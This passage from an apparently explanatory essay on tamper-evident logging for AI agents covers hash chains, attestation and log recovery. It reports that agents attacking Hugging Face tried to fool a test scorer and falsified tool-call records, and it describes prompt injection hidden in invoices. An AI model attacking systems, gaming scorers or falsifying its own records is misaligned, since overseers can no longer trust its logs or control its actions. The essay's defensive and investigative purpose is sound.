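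The log then includes everything that passes through the gateway, but it may miss some of the agent's activity if C has another way out, such as an open internet connection. PCM can use a network monitor that reports connections separately. Ghosh also recommends running the signer under a different user account, on a different machine or in a different organisation from the agents it records.

If the fraud warning came from a database, a gateway would have recorded the database's reply, even if C never mentioned it to D. Someone could then have caught C's omission by comparing the reply with C's message. But the gateway can't record what the language model did with the warning internally.

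#### Receipts from both ends

When two parties each keep a record of a message, one of them can't omit it without detection. B could return a signed receipt for every message it gets from A, and A could keep the receipts. If B's log later lacks one of the messages, A's receipt proves that B received it.

The same idea works for tool calls. Ghosh mentions Notarized Agents, a system in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the action. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log with outside witnesses. The owner can then find actions that the agent's own log leaves out. This requires every service the agent uses to cooperate, and it doesn't help if the agent and the service both want to hide the action.

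#### Counters that someone else controls

Numbering the records in a chain doesn't reveal an event that the recorder skipped, because the next event gets the next number. Numbering helps if the other party assigns the numbers. Suppose the fraud-warning service numbers the warnings it sends to the company. If the company's log contains warnings 16 and 18, an auditor knows that 17 is missing. The auditor has to ask the service for its latest number to find out whether any warnings after 18 are missing too.

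#### Matching the log against other systems

Companies already compare their accounts with their bank statements, and they can do the same with an agent's log. Let $L$ be the set of payments in the log and $S$ the set on the bank statement. Then

$$S \setminus L$$

contains the payments that nobody recorded, and $L \setminus S$ contains recorded payments that the bank never made. Software could compare the two every night. Delivery notes, email servers and the supplier's own accounts can serve the same purpose for other steps.

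The comparison works only if the sources are independent. If C writes both the log and the company's payment ledger, the two will match even when both are wrong. A skipped check usually leaves no trace in any source, so the comparison can't reveal it.

The better protection against skipped checks is to make the next step depend on them. For example, D can refuse to pay without a record of the delivery check from an independent system. PCM supports this by letting the receiver list the claims that a given type of request must prove. D still depends on the company to have thought of every important check, and D can't require a record of a warning it doesn't know about.

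### Hardware that vouches for the recorder

A recorder outside the agent still runs on a computer that somebody administers. The company could replace the gateway's software with a version that leaves out certain payments. Remote attestation allows an outsider to check which software is running:

1. When the recorder starts in a protected part of the computer, the hardware computes a digest of its software, called a measurement.
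2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the company can't extract.
3. D checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published digest of the approved recorder.

*RFC 9334*, the IETF's general architecture for attestation, calls the component where this process starts a "root of trust". D must still trust the company that made this component, but that is normally the chip manufacturer, which has no stake in a particular invoice.

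TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, applies attestation to AI agents. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), which took over the specification in August 2026, the security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A TRACE record is a signed file that contains, among other things:

- the model's name and version, and a digest of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
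- the hardware platform and the measurement of the software
- a digest of the policy that the agent had to follow, and whether the system enforced it
- the sensitivity of the data
- the number of tool calls and a digest of their transcript

Version 0.1 supports protected computing on Intel and AMD processors and on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AMD's technology encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that cloud administrators can't read it. This makes it much harder for an administrator to steal the recorder's signing key. The record can include the matching public key, so D can connect later signatures to the software that the hardware measured.

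#### What attestation leaves unproved

IETF's *RATS and Behavioral Evidence* (2026), an Internet-Draft, points out that attestation alone doesn't establish what a system will do afterwards or provide a verifiable record of what it did. TRACE partly fills this gap with the digest of the tool transcript, but if A can reach the internet without going through the measured software, the transcript won't include those calls. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore overstates what TRACE can do when he says, in a quote published by Infosecurity Magazine, that with it "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did".

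A measurement also doesn't show that the software behaved as intended while running. *TRACES* (2024), an unrelated design for small embedded devices, notes that ordinary attestation misses attacks that take control of a running program without changing its code. Prompt injection is similar because text hidden in the invoice can make A report the wrong account without changing the digests of its software, policy or model.

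The digest of the model's weights is useful only if the hardware can measure them. If the bookkeeping firm runs an open-weight model on its own protected computer, it can show which model A used. If A sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, the firm's hardware can't measure those weights, and D has to rely on that company to identify the model. The digest of the policy identifies the policy but doesn't show that it is any good, since a policy without a payment limit also has a valid digest.

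TRACE is also new. Its developers labelled version 0.1 a preview and warned that later versions might be incompatible with it. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so the count doesn't show how many companies use TRACE.

Attestation is most useful when, as with D, the company that runs the recorder has a reason to alter it and the company that relies on it can't inspect the machine. The company runs B and C itself, so a gateway under a separate administrator and a nightly comparison with the bank statement would probably prevent more losses there than attestation, with less effort.

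## What to rely on when the original chain may be compromised

Every check of a hash chain compares data with a reference. D hashes A's record and compares the result with a stored digest, or compares the chain's head with a copy that an outsider kept. A match shows that the data haven't changed since someone made the reference. If the data were already false by then, they will still match.

Suppose A reported a thief's account number, and the recorder wrote it into the original chain, which is the chain as first written at the source. Let $m$ be that record and $r = H(m)$ the reference. A verifier accepts a record $x$ if

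$$H(x) = r$$

so the false record passes. Three weeks later, an honest employee notices the mistake and replaces the thief's account with the supplier's. The corrected record has a different digest, and the verifier reports tampering.

In the toy chain, replacing the first message, 12, with 13 changed the head from 84 to 23. If 13 is the true value, a verifier that trusts 84 will reject the correction just as it would reject a forgery.

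To find a mistake in the chain, someone has to compare the record with information that never passed through the chain, such as the account number in the supplier's signed contract. Adding more anchors or witnesses doesn't help, because they preserve whatever mistakes the chain already contained.

It is therefore better to correct a chain by adding to it. The company leaves A's record unchanged and adds a new one with the old record's digest, the right account number, the name of the person who made the correction and the evidence for it. The false record will still pass every check, so D must look for later corrections before it pays.

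### Where the fault can lie

Liu and Yu list the trusted components of their design, including the software that signs an agent's output, the signing key, the registry of known keys and the verifier, and explain what goes wrong if each one fails. The table below does the same for the invoice agents. Each row assumes that only one component is compromised.

| Compromised component | What a valid check still shows | What could expose the fault |
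|---|---|---|
| Source, such as a forged PDF | The agents' records of it are intact | The supplier's contract, or a call to the supplier on a known number |
| Agent | What the agent reported | An independent reading of the PDF, or the company register's own record of a lookup |
| Recorder | Nobody has changed the records since the recorder wrote them | Messages that other companies kept, or the bank statement |
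| Signing key | Someone who had the key signed these bytes | The real owner's records, or an anchor from before the theft |
| Holder | The records agree with one another and with any head that an outsider kept | An older head or a copy of the records from outside the company |
| Witness | The links and signatures are valid, but other readers may have a different version | A public anchor, or another reader's head |
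| Verifier's software or key list | Nothing | A separately written verifier, and keys obtained directly from their owners |

Hash chains and anchors are best at exposing a dishonest holder. The compromise in the last row is the most serious, because a compromised verifier can report success for any data. D's operator should regularly test the verifier with a chain that contains a deliberate error. This test catches a verifier that accepts everything, but not one that accepts bad chains only from a particular thief, so a second verifier from a different supplier is worth using for large payments. The operator should also check the key list regularly.

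One break-in often compromises several components. The company's recorder, signing key and stored chain may all be on servers with the same administrator, whose password would give an intruder control of all three. D's operator should therefore count how many separate organisations an attacker would have to corrupt. Two valid signatures from unrelated companies protect a payment better than ten from one company's server.

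Ghosh's PCM moves trust to another component but still depends on an honest signer. For a large payment, D therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come through that signer.

### How far back the damage goes

Records from before a compromise may still be reliable. Suppose the company anchors the chain's head every day at noon. An intruder takes over the recorder and the stored chain at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, and the company notices on Friday.

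- Records up to noon on Wednesday keep their integrity, because changing any of them would contradict Wednesday's anchor.
- An honest recorder wrote the records between noon and three, but the intruder could have rewritten them before Thursday's anchor. Keys that change after every record would protect these too, if the recorder had erased the old keys.
- Records after three o'clock may have been false from the start. Thursday's anchor is genuine, but it may preserve false records.

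A company will rarely know exactly when a break-in happened. The first suspicious event only shows that the compromise had happened by then, since an intruder may wait for weeks before doing anything noticeable. The compromised log is unreliable for dating it, because the intruder could have faked entries to make the break-in look more recent. Login records at the cloud provider or a complaint from an unpaid supplier are better evidence, provided the intruder had no access to the systems that hold them.

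If the date of the compromise remains unknown, the company should go back to the last independently confirmed head, meaning the latest one that an outsider kept and whose records someone had compared with outside sources. An anchor alone isn't enough, because the compromise may be older than the anchor. Suppose accountants compared the log with bank statements and suppliers' accounts on 30 June, and the payment provider kept a copy of that day's head. The company can then rely on the payments up to 30 June and treat everything later as suspect. The accountants' check wouldn't confirm anything they didn't compare, such as whether C had looked at the delivery notes.

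The company could narrow the period by asking suppliers to confirm a random sample of records from each week. If the intruder falsified a fraction $f$ of a week's records, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is about

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A sample of ten records will almost certainly include a false one if half the records are false, but if only one in 200 is false, a sample of 50 will include no false records about 78 per cent of the time. The company therefore still has to check every large payment individually.

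### What the Hugging Face logs showed

Investigators faced these problems in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. From these, the company reconstructed a timeline, worked out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

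The log didn't show who was behind the attack. Hugging Face recognised an autonomous system of AI agents but couldn't tell which language model it used. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents ran on its own models, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

Hugging Face later released a detailed technical timeline, which Willison (2026) shared on 28 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage that says about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July were recovered. They came from logs on a code sandbox that the attackers had used. Brian Kuan, who wrote the halo-record logging program, told Help Net Security that investigators could retrieve only some of the agents' logs.

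Even an accurate log of actions can leave investigators guessing at the motive. Hugging Face had inferred from such a log that the attackers wanted to steal the solutions to a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with their recorded reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. After reading the reasoning, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

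The records also suggest different starting dates. The first action Hugging Face recovered is from 9 July, but METR dates the attack on the company to 11 July. The agents had probably used the sandbox for other work first, so the first entry in a log may not be the start of a break-in.

#### Transcripts with false entries

About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, where the agent had run a different command from the one recorded. A hash chain would have protected the false entries as well as the true ones, because the agents interfered before the system recorded the calls.

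METR could still use most of the material. To falsify a tool call, an agent first had to take steps that were visible in its transcript, so METR could see where the record became unreliable. METR found no sign that agents had managed to alter earlier entries by 13 July, though many had wanted to. The agents' recorded reasoning was also useful, because they often discussed the deception openly. In one test, an agent made a command that should have printed "REAL" appear to print "SPOOFTEST", then noted that the trick had worked.

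The 7 per cent figure is probably an underestimate. METR used a language model to search the transcripts, and the model missed at least one agent known to have falsified its tool calls. All the falsifications METR saw were small, obvious tests, and METR couldn't rule out more careful ones.

METR also depended on OpenAI, which held the transcripts and supplied them. The first datasets were incomplete. OpenAI later provided a larger set, and METR verified that it contained the vast majority of the relevant activity. Some activity was still missing, and METR had to reconstruct the times of many events. Regular anchors outside OpenAI would at least have given firmer dates.

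Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. The two companies kept their records on separate systems, so the matching records are much stronger evidence of the date than either record alone.

### Rebuilding the records

If a company finds false records, hashing or signing the whole log again with new keys won't correct them, because the new digests and signatures cover the same false account number. A signature made in October shows only that the signer had the records in October. Overwriting the old digests also does harm, because investigators need them to compare the log with earlier anchors.

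Restoring a backup made before the holder rewrote the chain will recover the original records. But if the recorder wrote false records in the first place, the backup will contain them too.

The company has to return to the sources and rebuild from there:

1. Stop payments that depend on the suspect records. Copy the whole chain, including the false parts, and anchor its head so that nobody can alter the evidence during the investigation.
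2. Remove the cause. Hugging Face closed the vulnerability that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing others as a precaution. New keys are of little use on a machine that the intruder still controls.
3. Choose the last independently confirmed head. Compare every later record with its source, such as the order in the purchasing system, the supplier's own copy of the invoice or the bank statement. Mark each record as confirmed, contradicted or unconfirmed.
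4. Start a new chain. Its first record should contain both the last confirmed head and the head of the suspect chain, along with the reason for the break. Then write each correction as a new record with the digest of the one it corrects.
5. Tell everyone who may have used the false records. D's operator has its own copies, and they will still pass verification.

It makes sense to start the third step with unpaid invoices and recent large payments, because the company may still be able to stop or recover these payments.

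Some records can't be rebuilt. Running A on the PDF again produces a new reading, which may be correct but isn't evidence of what A reported in July. If C's approval exists only in the suspect chain, the company can't verify it and needs a new approval from a person. The new record should carry the date it was made, since backdating it would create another false record.

The hash chain alone doesn't show who relied on a false record, because every later record commits to the false one through its digest, even if it concerns a different supplier. To show that C's approval used A's reading, C's record must explicitly refer to A's record as a basis for the approval. Recording these references from the start takes little effort and could save an investigator days of work.

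### What checking achieves, in numbers

An invented example shows how much a check can achieve. Suppose 2 per cent of messages are false at their origin, and an attacker alters 3 per cent in transit, independently of whether they were true. An altered message always counts as bad. Without any checks, the share of bad messages is

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.97 = 0.0494$$

or about 4.9 per cent. Out of 10,000 messages, 494 are bad. A perfect integrity check rejects the 300 that someone altered and passes the other 9,700. Of these, 194 were false from the start, which is 2 per cent. The check has more than halved the share of bad messages, but improving it further can't bring the share below 2 per cent.

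Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the writer of the original chain is compromised. An honest writer's messages are still false 2 per cent of the time, while half of a compromised writer's messages are false. The expected share of false messages among those that pass is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.068$$

or 6.8 per cent. This is worse than the 4.9 per cent in the first case without any checking, even though every one of these messages passes.

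The average of 6.8 per cent hides a large difference between the two possible writers. In any particular chain, the share is either about 2 per cent or about 50 per cent, so a few comparisons with outside sources can reveal a lot. If D checks one random message and finds it false, the probability that the writer is compromised rises from 10 to about 74 per cent. If D checks $n$ messages and finds them all true, the probability becomes

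$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5^n}{0.1 \times 0.5^n + 0.9 \times 0.98^n}$$

For five messages, this is about 0.4 per cent. The expected share of false messages among the rest is then 2.2 per cent, almost as low as for a writer known to be honest.

The result assumes that a compromised writer lies half the time. A patient thief might write thousands of true records and falsify only one large payment. Five spot checks would then reveal almost nothing, so D's operator shouldn't treat a long record of honest messages as proof that the next message about a large payment is true.

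### Why copies add no support

D may receive the same account number from A, B and C because B and C copied A's reading. Their agreement is then no evidence that A read the number correctly. If A is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the others copy it faithfully, all three are wrong 2 per cent of the time. Three independent readings with the same error rate would all be wrong 8 times in a million.

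Many sources of evidence are neither copies nor fully independent. Suppose A and another agent both read the PDF. There is a 1 per cent chance that hidden text fools them both and, if it doesn't, each has a separate 1 per cent chance of misreading the number. One agent alone is then wrong about 2 per cent of the time. If $c$ is the chance of the shared failure and $e$ the chance of a separate error, the probability that both are wrong is

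$$c + (1 - c)e^2 = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0101$$

The second reader cuts the risk from 2 to 1 per cent. Adding a third or a hundredth reader of the same PDF reduces it almost no further, because the hidden text can mislead all of them. Checking the supplier's contract once would help more than adding those readers.

Public reports of the Hugging Face attack show how easily repeated claims can be mistaken for confirmation. SANS Internet Storm Center, Schneier and Kuan all give a figure of 17,000 or more events or actions, but the figure traces back to Hugging Face's own publications in each case, so the three reports are not independent evidence for it.

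A chain can help D recognise copies. If B's and C's records both refer to A's reading, D can trace them back and count them as one source. This fails if B copied the reading without recording where it came from. D should therefore assume that two reports share a source unless it has reason to think otherwise, such as evidence that one came from the supplier's own system.

### How much evidence an agent should ask for

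A receiving agent can't remove every doubt about a chain, and phoning the supplier to confirm every small order of pens would waste time. A sensible rule is to require more independent evidence when a false message could do more harm.

For payments, this can be a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that a message is false, $L$ the loss if D acts on it, and $q$ the chance that one outside check misses a false message. If the checks fail independently of one another, D should make enough of them, $n$, that

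$$p \, q^n L \le t$$

where $t$ is the expected loss per payment that the company is willing to accept. The following table uses the 6.8 per cent from the earlier example, checks that each miss one false message in ten, and a limit of 5 euros.

| Loss if the message is false | Expected loss without outside checks | Checks needed | Expected loss after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | 3.40 euros | 0 | 3.40 euros |
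| 420 euros | 28.56 euros | 1 | 2.86 euros |
| 4,200 euros | 285.60 euros | 2 | 2.86 euros |
| 42,000 euros | 2,856 euros | 3 | 2.86 euros |

A payment ten times as large needs only one more check, so the rule is practical for large amounts. For the usual invoice of 4,200 euros, D could look up which account the payment provider has used for this supplier before, and ask the receiving bank whether the account to be paid belongs to the supplier. For 42,000 euros, someone could also phone the supplier, using the number in the contract rather than the one on the invoice, which a forger would have supplied.

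The probabilities are guesses. $p$ is probably higher for large payments because thieves prefer them, which is a further reason to check those payments more carefully. A thief who knows the limits may also split 42,000 euros into ten invoices of 4,200, so D's operator should add up the payments to each supplier, or to each new account, over a period such as a month.

An expected loss isn't a good basis for a decision when the harm is hard to express in euros or impossible to undo. If an agent is about to delete a company's only copy of its records, a person should confirm the action through a separate channel. Delaying an action can also reduce the harm. D could hold the first payment to a new account for two days to give the real supplier time to object.

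A failed check should stop the payment, but it doesn't prove fraud. The cause may be an honest correction or two programs that write the same number differently. D should ask for the original record and an explanation. If D treated every failure as an attack, someone could stop the company's payments by damaging its chain.

Anthropic publishes related guidance for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. When one Claude agent directs others, it should treat their replies, including any instructions in them, as information rather than as commands it must follow. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of a low-quality website. It should also give the businesses that deploy it less benefit of the doubt the more harm their instructions could do.

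The guidance also says that Claude should be wary of text in a user's message that claims to come from the business or from Anthropic, unless something verifies the claim. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. By the same reasoning, D could act on an unsigned request to pause a payment but refuse an unsigned request to make one, because a short delay usually does much less harm than paying a thief. The pause should expire unless someone confirms it, or an attacker could use such requests to block payments indefinitely.

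Such guidance influences a language model but doesn't guarantee what it will do, especially if hidden text in an invoice has already steered it. So the company should put the payment limits and required checks into ordinary software that D's model can't change. The model can ask for more evidence than the software requires, but it can't accept less.
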